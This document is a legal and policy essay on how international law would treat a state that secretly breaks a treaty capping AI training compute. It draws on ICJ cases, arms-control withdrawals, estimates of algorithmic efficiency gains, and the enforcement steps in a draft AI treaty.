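A countermeasure is a breach that an injured state commits to make another state stop its own breach. Under Articles 49 to 54, it must respond to an actual wrong, target only the responsible state and be proportionate to the injury. It must also be reversible as far as possible and cannot involve force.

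Slovakia argued that even if Variant C was illegal, it was justified as a countermeasure. Hungary had broken the treaty first, and Czechoslovakia had asked it many times to resume work. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument because Czechoslovakia had taken sole control of a river that Hungary had a right to share, which made the diversion disproportionate. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether the diversion was reversible.

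A government that breaks an AI treaty because its rival cheated first is relying on the law of countermeasures. If it is wrong about the rival, it has no excuse, however sincere its belief. The Soviet officials who wrongly believed in a secret American germ-weapons programme, for example, could not have justified their own programme as a countermeasure.

Proof that the rival cheated would not be enough either. Suppose sixty states accept the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, one of them secretly trains a model with three times that amount, and a second responds with a forbidden run of its own. At best, the second state has an excuse for breaking its promise to the first, but not for breaking its promise to the 58 others, which did nothing wrong. This problem would not arise in a treaty between the United States and China alone. Even then, the response would have to be proportionate, and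 a run of 10^27 FLOP would be more than 300 times the size of the one that provoked it. It is also doubtful that the response could be reversed. The state could delete the model, but its staff would still know how to build another, and inspectors would find it hard to rule out a hidden copy.

### Necessity

Necessity is the closest legal equivalent of the defensive claim, because a state can plead it even if no one else has done wrong. Under Article 25, a state can plead necessity only if the breach is the "only way" to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the obligation rules out the plea.

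Hungary argued that the project would damage groundwater and wildlife along the Danube and endanger the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. The court accepted that protecting these was an essential interest but was not convinced that the peril was established or imminent. Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that nobody could yet evaluate the environmental effects. The court held that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough.

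Hungary also had other options. It could have added gravel to the river to counter erosion or purified the river water for Budapest, and the higher cost did not matter. Finally, Hungary had helped cause the situation. It had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, asked to slow the work in 1983 and to speed it up in 1989, then stopped it three months later. The court reached these conclusions without deciding which country's scientists were right about the environment.

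Part of the judgment could help a state with a covert AI programme, because the court said that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable when the state acts. But a 20% chance of a rival's breakthrough, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, is not a certainty. The state's lawyers could reply that a well-evidenced 20% risk of national defeat is itself an established peril, since the court accepted that "peril" implies risk. International courts have not settled how probable a catastrophe must be to support a plea of necessity, and this is the most uncertain point in applying the plea to advanced AI.

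The "only way" condition is harder to meet. A state that feared a rival's project could expose it, demand an inspection, ask to do supervised research or leave the treaty under its terms. The state would have to show that none of these options would have worked, including the slower or more expensive ones.

A secret attempt at superintelligence would also threaten the essential interests of other countries if there were a serious chance of losing control of the system. The draft rule that the court applied in 1997 protected only the interests of the state to which the duty was owed. The International Law Commission extended that protection to the international community in the 2001 text, which makes necessity harder to plead for work that endangers everyone. The plea might still meet this condition if a state had only trained a small model that slightly exceeded a cap.

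A treaty can rule out the plea of necessity without mentioning it, if its rules are meant for the emergencies in which a state would make that plea. A treaty limiting AI arguably does this if its limits are supposed to hold when rivals fear each other.

A better example of necessity is Britain's response to the wreck of the Torrey Canyon, an oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Oil was already spilling and other efforts had failed when Britain openly bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. No state protested. Britain never gave a legal justification, but lawyers often cite the case.

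### Material breach by another party

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a party to a two-state treaty end or suspend it if the other party commits a material breach. If the treaty has more parties, the others can end or suspend it by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party can also suspend its own duties if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". This last rule suits arms control, where each state's restraint depends on everyone else's, and would probably suit a cap on AI. A government with proof that its rival was secretly building a superintelligence could therefore suspend its own duties under the cap without proving an emergency.

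Hungary called Variant C a material breach, but it gave notice ending the treaty too early. The court held that Czechoslovakia's construction work was only preparation, which it could still have abandoned. Czechoslovakia broke the treaty when it diverted the river in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice. Even if Hungary had waited, the court held, its right to end the treaty would have been damaged because its own breach had led to the diversion. Hungary also argued that a treaty both sides had broken could not survive. The court disagreed, because otherwise states could escape their treaties by pointing to each other's violations.

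Whether preparing for a forbidden AI programme breaches a treaty depends on the treaty's wording. If the treaty bans only large training runs, a half-built data centre is preparation, and a rival that ends the treaty over it makes Hungary's mistake of acting before a breach has occurred. The MIRI draft limits unmonitored chips, so a hidden stockpile would itself be a breach, and other parties could respond sooner if the breach was serious enough to be material.

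A state that started its covert programme before its rival did cannot use the rival's breach to justify its earlier work. If its programme provoked the rival's, the state may also lose the right to end the treaty over that breach.

### Fundamental change of circumstances

Article 62 is the main legal basis for claiming that a treaty is outdated. The change in circumstances must be fundamental and unforeseen, and the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. The change must also radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach.

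Hungary cited the political upheaval of 1989, the project's falling profitability, better environmental knowledge and new environmental law as changes that justified ending the treaty. The International Court of Justice accepted that politics had mattered when the treaty was signed in 1977, but found it too loosely connected to the treaty's purpose, which was to produce energy, control floods and improve navigation. The court saw no evidence that profits had fallen far enough to transform the parties' obligations. The advances in environmental knowledge and law were not completely unforeseen, and the treaty's clauses on water quality and nature let the parties take account of them. The court added that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed only in exceptional cases.

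An AI treaty with adjustable limits would make the plea even harder to sustain. The MIRI draft already allows for better algorithms, so a state could hardly call them unforeseen. An unexpected discovery that let anyone train a dangerous model on ordinary computers would be a better ground. If states had accepted the limits because inspectors could enforce them, the discovery would remove an essential basis of their consent.

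The state would still have to show that its obligations had been transformed. Its duty not to train large models would be unchanged, but obeying would leave it more exposed to cheats. In a 1973 fisheries dispute between Britain and Iceland, the court asked whether the burden had grown so much that performance had become essentially different. Lawyers could disagree about whether that burden includes the extra danger or only what the state has to do. The second reading is closer to the words "extent of obligations".

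### Security exceptions

How far a state can judge its own security needs depends heavily on the wording of a treaty's security exception. The Nicaragua case also involved a 1956 treaty of friendship that allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests". The United States used this clause to defend its trade embargo of May 1985. The court held that it could decide whether the embargo was necessary, because the clause did not refer to measures that a party "considers" necessary. It found no evidence that Nicaragua's policies, which the United States had criticised for four years, had become a threat to American security that May.

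The World Trade Organization's (WTO) main agreement on trade in goods does contain the word "considers". In 2016 Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia argued that only Russia could judge its security needs, and the United States supported that view. In Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019), a WTO panel disagreed. It held that the panel had to decide, as a matter of fact, whether there was a war or "other emergency in international relations". The state could define its own essential security interests, but it had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to be at least a plausible way of protecting them.

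Russia won the case anyway, because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly connected to it. The United States still rejects this kind of review. When WTO panels found in December 2022 that its steel and aluminium tariffs did not meet the emergency test, it refused to accept the rulings.

If an AI treaty allowed whatever a party considered necessary for its security, it would protect most covert programmes, much as the Council of Europe convention's exclusions do. The party would have to act in good faith, but there would be almost no other limit. An exception for measures that are actually "necessary" would let a court or treaty body examine the evidence. If a treaty has no security exception, a state cannot assume one. Security is the reason for a cap on military AI, so the cap would mean little if any party could set it aside by citing security.

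### What secrecy costs

Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. In the Nicaragua case, the court treated the United States' failure to report as evidence against its claim of self-defence, but not as an automatic bar to it. Before taking countermeasures, a state must call on the violator to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. A hidden countermeasure also makes little sense, because a rival that does not know about it has no reason to change its behaviour.

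A state that wants to end or suspend a treaty because of a material breach or changed circumstances has to notify the other parties and give reasons. Article 65 of the Vienna Convention normally requires at least three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. Hungary gave six days' notice in 1992 when it tried to end its dam treaty with Czechoslovakia. Under Article 45, a state that knows about a breach or a change of circumstances can lose the right to rely on it by behaving as though the treaty still applied. A government that discovered its rival's cheating, kept certifying its own compliance and secretly built a forbidden model would probably lose that right.

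The necessity defence does not require a state to give notice, but a state that never raised the problem will struggle to prove that a breach was the only way to solve it. Secrecy weakens a state's case less under a security exception. In a WTO dispute, Russia described its security interests vaguely and only after Ukraine had complained, but the panel accepted this.

A state whose programme is exposed still has some legal arguments. Article 65 lets a state that gave no notice raise its grounds when another party accuses it of a breach, but this does not make years of earlier work lawful. Article 52 of the International Law Commission's text permits urgent countermeasures without the usual announcement or offer to negotiate if they are needed to preserve the state's rights, but the state must first have called on the violator to comply.

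Some governments want more freedom to act without notice. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion need not always give notice first, because notice could expose sensitive capabilities. A state with a covert AI programme could make the same argument. But Wright was talking about a response to a wrong that had already happened, while most covert programmes would be started in anticipation of one.

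### When survival is at stake

The best case for secrecy is that a state facing an extreme threat cannot be expected to announce its defence. Suppose a government has good evidence that a rival will have, within months, a superintelligence that could disable the government's nuclear deterrent. If the government gave notice of its own programme, the rival might speed up, sabotage that programme or attack. A rule requiring notice would therefore protect a rival that is breaking the treaty at the expense of the state it threatens.

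The law makes some allowance for states that have no time to negotiate. After British forces destroyed the American steamer Caroline in 1837, the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". But a covert AI programme needs chips, buildings, staff and months of training. A government that spent three years on one had time to deliberate, and usually had time to alert the treaty body in confidence. Urgency might excuse a failure to do so in the first few weeks.

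The International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons gives the argument more support. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of these weapons. The court answered that their threat or use would generally be illegal, but that it could not "conclude definitively" about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. Rosalyn Higgins, one of the dissenters, objected that the court should have resolved the question.

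Some lawyers read the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons to mean that a state's survival can override almost any rule. Others think the court failed to reach an answer and so permitted nothing. The second view is more convincing for a breach of an AI treaty, because the court was considering the use of a weapon in self-defence, not years of secret development before any attack. It also held unanimously that any threat or use of nuclear weapons must comply with treaties that deal specifically with them. A state that had accepted a specific limit on AI would therefore be in a weaker position than one bound only by general rules, although the court never explained what happens if obeying such a treaty would threaten a state's survival.

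A government that believed it was about to be destroyed would probably build the system whatever its lawyers said. But the legality of building it would still affect whether other states could take countermeasures or suspend the treaty, and what compensation they could claim.

| Ground | Main conditions | Likely result for a covert AI programme | Where lawyers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence (Article 21; UN Charter, Article 51) | An armed attack; a necessary and proportionate response; a report to the Security Council | Fails if the rival has only built a capability; arguable after a real attack | Whether an imminent attack is enough; what the 1996 opinion permits when survival is at stake |
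| Countermeasures (Articles 49 to 54) | An earlier wrong by the target; a demand to comply; notice and an offer to negotiate; proportionality; reversibility where possible | Fails if the rival did not cheat; very weak where innocent parties are owed the same duty | Whether a state can skip notice to protect secret capabilities |
| Necessity (Article 25) | A grave and imminent peril; no other way; no serious harm to others' essential interests; no contribution to the peril | Very likely fails, usually because the state had other options | How probable a catastrophe must be; whether an arms limit excludes the plea implicitly |
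| Material breach by another party (Vienna Convention, Article 60) | A breach of the same treaty that has already happened; notice with reasons | Can free a state openly for the future; does not excuse earlier secret work | Whether a state that raises the breach only after exposure can excuse any of its past conduct |
| Fundamental change of circumstances (Vienna Convention, Article 62) | An unforeseen change; an essential basis of consent; radically transformed obligations; notice with reasons | Very likely fails if the treaty has adjustable limits | Whether greater danger from complying counts as a transformed obligation |
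| Security exception | Depends on the treaty's wording | Unavailable if the treaty has none; hard to prove under "necessary"; may succeed under "considers necessary" | Whether anyone may review a state's judgment of its own security |

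## Testing the claim that the treaty is outdated

A plea of changed circumstances under Article 62 will very likely fail in court, but the state that makes it may still be right about the facts. The treaty body has to check, because an outdated treaty needs changing even if the state that points this out has broken it. "Outdated" can mean that technology has advanced beyond what the rules cover, that a rival outside the treaty has appeared, or that the threat to the state has grown. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

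| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What it may justify if true |
|---|---|---|
| Technology has outrun the rules | Measurements of what a permitted activity can now produce | A revision, which may have to make the rules stricter |
| A rival outside the treaty has appeared | The rival's capability, and how fast it is growing | Talks to bring the rival in, or withdrawal if it refuses |
| The threat has grown | Hostile acts or a build-up since the state joined, and reasons to think the forbidden weapon would help | Withdrawal, or a temporary exception that the other parties accept |

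The treaty body should also ask whether the negotiators foresaw the change. If they did, the treaty probably offers a way to deal with it, and the state has to explain why it chose a different one. Governments have made all three claims openly since 2001, mostly without breaking the treaty they complained about.

### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty had no end date, but it let a party leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and the party had to say what those events were. In diplomatic notes reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles since 1972. It also noted that the Soviet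 Union, its original treaty partner, no longer existed. Bush also cited the attacks of 11 September in a speech that day.

The claim about missiles was sound. North Korea had fired a multi-stage rocket over Japan in 1998, and in 2017 it tested a missile that could reach the United States. The other reasons were weaker, because a missile defence could not have stopped the hijacked airliners of 11 September, and the United States had kept to the treaty for ten years after the Soviet collapse.

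Washington had first tried to persuade Russia to leave the treaty jointly. Vladimir Putin refused, and he called the American decision "mistaken" in a statement that Lavrov's *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001) passed to the UN. But he accepted that the treaty gave the United States the right to leave, and said that the decision did not threaten Russia and that Russia could overcome missile defences. The Pentagon had postponed tests that might have broken the treaty, and it began digging interceptor silos in Alaska only after the American notice of withdrawal expired in June 2002.

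The exit was lawful, but it had drawbacks. Russia abandoned START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never taken effect, although the two presidents had signed a shorter agreement on warheads a few weeks earlier. In 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo as answers to American missile defences. Russia may have wanted these weapons anyway, but in 2026 American officials listed both among their reasons for calling another treaty outdated.

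### Five states leave the landmine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its parties to make, store, transfer or use anti-personnel landmines. It had 166 parties before the recent withdrawals (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister did the same in April. All five states gave notice between late June and August. They cited the increased military danger from Russia, which borders them all (Reuters, *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty*, 2025). Notice again lasted six months. According to the charity MAG, the Baltic states would leave on 27 December, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

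The five states could point to a change in Russia's conduct but not to a new rival, since they knew when they accepted the ban that Russia had never joined it. Finland and Poland joined in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea and ten before it invaded the rest of Ukraine. The threat had plainly grown, but it is harder to say whether landmines are a good answer to it. At the parties' meeting in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the five states' security concerns, while others denied that any military value could outweigh the harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) called the added risk to civilians unnecessary.

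The meeting expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this too mild. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again, which was unlawful until their notice periods for withdrawal had ended.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave the same way, because a withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty does not take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. Ukraine's president signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but in July the government told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The notice, in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is a single sentence that refers to the Vienna Convention as its basis without naming an article or giving a reason. The news site Babel reported that parliament had approved a suspension until Russia's aggression stopped completely,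 with 299 votes in favour. The foreign ministry explained the decision to withdraw by saying that Russia, which was not a party to the treaty, had used mines on a huge scale and gained an "asymmetric advantage" (Ukrinform's *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*).

Few governments disputed those facts. They objected instead that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances" and has no clause on suspension. Human Rights Watch (2025) also argued that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on which Ukraine relied, does not apply during armed conflict. That claim goes further than the Convention itself, which leaves the effect of hostilities on treaties to other rules. A stronger objection is that Ukraine made its promise to some 160 other states, which did not include Russia.

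Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the parties that formally objected, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. The December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Mine Action Review, a group that monitors mine clearance, says Ukraine's notice has no legal effect. If that is right, Ukraine breaches the treaty whenever it acquires or uses a banned mine. The United States had announced in November 2024, eight months before the notice, that it would supply Ukraine with such mines.

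Ukraine's legal case is weak, but the other parties learned of its position within days and could contest it. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) reported no information by October that Ukraine had used the mines. Ukraine announced the suspension even though it was fighting for its survival and had no lawful way to leave the treaty, which makes it harder for a state at peace to argue that it had no choice but secrecy.

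### The expiry of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026, after its one permitted extension, so neither country had to withdraw from it or break it to end the limits.

The American argument was mainly about China, which was outside the treaty. Rubio, the US secretary of state, wrote in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control* that China's build-up had made arms control between only two countries "obsolete". He put China's stockpile at more than 600 warheads, up from the low 200s in 2020, and expected it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, called the limits "no longer relevant" in a speech reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He also complained about Russia's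 new cruise missile and torpedo, and about its thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, none of which the treaty covered.

These complaints differ in strength. China's growth is a real change, and a United States limited to parity with Russia might have to deter both countries at once. The short-range weapons were a flaw in the original bargain rather than a later change, since American negotiators knew about them in 2010 but could not get Russia to include them. The new Russian systems fall somewhere between, because the treaty let either side raise new kinds of strategic weapon in a joint commission.

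Russia made its own version of the claim when it suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing both a fundamental change in its security and a material breach by Washington. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) includes American missile defence, which the ABM Treaty had once restricted, in Russia's complaint. Yet Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits, and the United States said it would do the same. Both governments therefore still saw some value in limits that each had reason to call outdated.

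In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). A week after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, warned that Russia could quickly add warheads to its missiles if the United States began to expand.

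China refused to join talks "at this stage" and said the two larger powers should cut first. Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but no negotiations had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). So the American claim was largely true, but acting on it has so far removed the legal limits on Russia without putting any on China.

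A US-China treaty on AI could face the same problem with a third country. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by those two alone would hold until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. That is long enough to bring the third country in or give notice of withdrawal, so a party that secretly broke the treaty as soon as the newcomer appeared could not claim it had no time to do either.

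### What a state gains by cheating

A state caught cheating on a treaty may claim that the treaty was outdated. The main weakness in this claim is that, by staying in, the state showed it still benefited from its rivals' restraint. If the treaty had really become useless, the state would have lost little by leaving openly and freeing its rivals to do the same.

Russia's 9M729 missile is the clearest example. Russia had a real complaint about countries outside the INF Treaty and could have withdrawn, but it developed the missile in secret while the treaty still restrained the United States.

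An adviser can check this claim against dated records. A state that believed a treaty was failing should have complained to the other parties, proposed an amendment or at least asked its own lawyers about withdrawal before the forbidden work began. If the state first complained after inspectors found the site, the claim is probably an excuse. Earlier complaints would suggest that the grievance was sincere, but they would not explain why the state hid the work.

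Giving notice of withdrawal can still be dangerous. The United States ran little risk in 2001, and the states that left the landmine ban had NATO's protection, but a small country with no allies might reasonably be more afraid. Even so, the danger lasts only as long as the notice period, so a covert programme that runs for several years needs another justification.

### How better algorithms overtake a limit

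Technology was not the main complaint in any of these departures, but it is the most likely reason for an AI treaty to become outdated. The MIRI draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring from 10^22. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^24 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^22, after three years. It would fall below the monitoring threshold after log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. From then on, anyone could train it without permission on the 16 H100s that the draft allows outside monitored facilities.

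Scher and colleagues take the threefold figure from a 2024 study by Ho and others. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people round up to three, with an interval of about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

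More recent publications have not narrowed this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold, but it cites a 2024 study, apparently the same one, so it adds little independent support. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability* also cites a 3.2-fold annual fall in the cost of running open models at a fixed score on hard science questions, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. That is close to three, but it measures the cost of using a model rather than training one.

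The first two rows below are assumptions about a treaty that slows research. The others follow from the published estimates.

| Annual fall in computation needed | Needed after three years for what takes 10^24 FLOP today | Time until it falls below 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold (assumed: research limits work very well) | 5.8 × 10^23 | 25 years |
| 1.5-fold (assumed: research limits work fairly well) | 3.0 × 10^23 | 11 years |
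| 1.8-fold (slow end of the 2024 interval) | 1.7 × 10^23 | 7.9 years |
| 2.7-fold (central 2024 estimate) | 5.1 × 10^22 | 4.7 years |
| 3-fold (rounded figure) | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 years |
| 6.3-fold (fast end of the 2024 interval) | 3.9 × 10^21 | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold (highest estimate in *The Closing Window*) | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 years |

A treaty body that relied on these figures would have to review its thresholds at least annually, since the fastest estimate would make them obsolete in little more than a year. It should also test actual models, because the 2024 study measured how well models predict text, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls at the same rate.

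*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways of measuring this progress: how much less computation a fixed ability needs, and how much more ability a fixed amount of computation yields. The second may matter more to a treaty. The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, so training similar ones with less computation is not in itself alarming. But if progress is threefold a year, a run just under the present limit in three years' time would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train today, 27 times that limit.

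An AI treaty can therefore become outdated within a few years even if every party obeys it, but this kind of ageing calls for stricter limits. To hold permitted ability constant, the treaty body would have to cut both limits to a third each year. At that rate, the allowance of 16 unmonitored chips would shrink to less than one after three years. Better algorithms would not justify a state exceeding the ceiling, because they let it get the same result with less computation.

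Progress could also make a limit needlessly strict. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting their limit if researchers built up a record over years of solving alignment problems and could agree on which methods work. A state that thought this had happened could publish its evidence and ask for a higher limit. It would have no good reason to hide a safety method that might persuade the other states.

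The claim that the treaty is outdated is strongest if verification stops working. *The Closing Window* predicts that limits on computation will become unworkable if, for example, a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An honest party would then bear the treaty's burdens with no assurance that anyone else was complying, and would have good grounds to demand a different treaty or leave. Starting its own secret programme would not restore that assurance, and would add another danger that nobody could monitor.

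### Slowing the research

If the MIRI draft's restrictions on research slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the ability in the example would stay above the monitoring line for about 11 years instead of four. At 1.2-fold a year, it would stay there for 25 years.

Whether restrictions could achieve this depends on where progress comes from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains to the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both changes help more as training runs grow, and the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore result from larger training runs. If so, capping their size would itself slow algorithmic progress, and small runs would improve more slowly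 than the threefold figure implies.

The result is encouraging for a treaty, but it relies on extrapolation from smaller experiments, and the next important idea might work well at small scale. A cap on training runs would also do little to stop research that needs only a few chips.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size at the start of a treaty would reduce the 4.2 years to 2.4. Even if research limits held ordinary progress to 1.2-fold a year, such a discovery would reduce 25 years to about 14. A state that made one by accident would have a genuine reason to call the thresholds outdated. Under the draft, it would also have to report the discovery through secure channels that its own government sets up.

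### The price of leaving

The MIRI draft has no end date. It lets a country withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test the ABM Treaty used. The country must give twelve months' notice, as under the Outer Space Treaty, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days.

The draft adds conditions that go beyond any that Scher and colleagues could readily find in earlier treaties. During the notice period, the departing state must help the other parties confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either hand over every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to control approved by the executive council or make the chips permanently unusable. The same applies to its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still face sabotage or military attack if there were credible evidence that it was working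 towards superintelligence.

Without safeguards on withdrawal, a state could build up large data centres for permitted uses and then leave the treaty with them. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's ceiling, less than four months after its notice period ended. Scher and colleagues also fear that one departure would set off others and restart the AI race.

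An obvious objection is that few governments would join a treaty on these terms. A state that left would give up chips that its companies and hospitals used to run permitted AI. A state that had never joined would face export controls and the same threat of attack, but it would start with its chips. A country that doubted the treaty would last might therefore think it safer to stay out than to join and later have to leave. A legislature might also refuse to commit its successors to such harsh exit terms.

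Strict exit conditions could also make cheating more attractive. If a state must surrender its computing power before it can leave openly, it may prefer to run a secret programme. Ukraine's suspension of the landmine ban shows a milder form of the problem, since the treaty offered no lawful way out during a war. Strong verification would reduce the temptation to cheat, but better algorithms would weaken that verification over the same years in which states became more likely to want to leave.

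The conditions also seem unlikely to hold against a great power. The United States or China could give notice and keep its chips, and the others would have to accept this or use force. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or data centres in third countries that could seize them. These would be harder to defy, but they would make joining even less attractive.

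Negotiators could soften the terms by letting a departing state keep enough chips to run existing models, as long as inspectors stayed. That would answer much of the objection about cost. But the state could expel the inspectors later, as North Korea did in December 2002, a few weeks before announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

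## Enforcing the treaty

A treaty body has to get a covert programme stopped, whatever it thinks of the excuses for it. Arms control treaties generally try to do this in steps, starting with a private question and moving on to inspections, a formal finding of breach, penalties and, very rarely, force. Nobody has yet enforced a limit on advanced AI. The MIRI draft shows what the steps might look like, and the record from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons shows how well such steps have worked.

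### The steps in the MIRI draft

| Step | What the draft provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The accused party acknowledges it within 36 hours and explains within 5 days | Any party |
| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours of the council's call; at most 20 inspections a year in one party's territory | The executive council, by consensus |
| Finding of a violation | No deadline | The executive council |
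| Loss of rights | Extra monitoring, tighter limits on AI work, surrender of AI hardware | The executive council |
| Sanctions | Trade and asset restrictions, visa bans | The council can call for them; parties can also act alone |
| Referral to the UN Security Council | An appeal for action | Any party |
| "Protective actions" (Article XII) | Sabotage, seizure of chips or military action, as a last resort | Any party with credible evidence; the council reviews the action afterwards |

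Scher and colleagues based the early steps on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. They cut this to five because AI work moves quickly, and they think even five may be too long. If the council called for an inspection as soon as the explanation arrived, inspectors would enter about six days after the first complaint. In that time, 1,000 H100s would get about halfway to the draft's limit for one training run, while 10,000 could do about five times the permitted computation. Inspectors could therefore interrupt a forbidden run at a small site but not at a large one.

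While inspectors wait for access, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. This should stop anyone from removing racks of chips, but it is less useful against the loss of a trained model, which is only a file.

The limit of 20 inspections a year protects parties from harassment, but it also makes a covert programme easier to hide. If intelligence agencies had narrowed a search to 100 equally likely sites, a year's inspections would have a 20% chance of including the right one. The council can raise the limit by consensus.

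Protective action, the last step, is easier to reach than it first appears. Article XII allows it against work aimed at superintelligence, and under Article II parties must assume that aim whenever someone exceeds the training limits without authorisation. An unauthorised run 10% over the ceiling would therefore count as an attempt to build superintelligence. The responding state would still have to show that its action was necessary and proportionate, try milder measures first except in an emergency, and publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop.

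### A council on which the accused has a vote

The executive council acts by consensus and begins with only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. It could presumably also block a finding against itself or an order to surrender chips. Either could also shield a friendly state.

China could use the council to stop inspectors from visiting a suspected site for a day, but not to stop an American attack on that site, because protective actions need no vote. The council could review the attack afterwards, but the United States could block a finding that the attack was unjustified. A worried government has less reason to wait when the treaty makes milder steps easier to block than an attack.

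The veto exists because neither country is likely to join a treaty that lets others send inspectors into its military sites against its will. The draft also gives both countries other ways to check compliance. Each runs its own verification programme and receives everything the technical body learns, and any training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. But these inspectors work at declared sites, while challenge inspections are mainly for undeclared ones.

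The Chemical Weapons Convention reverses the default, so a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. On a council of two, that would leave nobody to vote when one member accused the other, so the inspection would take place. The limit of 20 inspections a year would still protect each country from harassment. Washington and Beijing might refuse such a rule, but it would remove the most obvious weakness in the procedure.

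### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the treaty, found that its samples did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made. In February 1993, using American satellite images, the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

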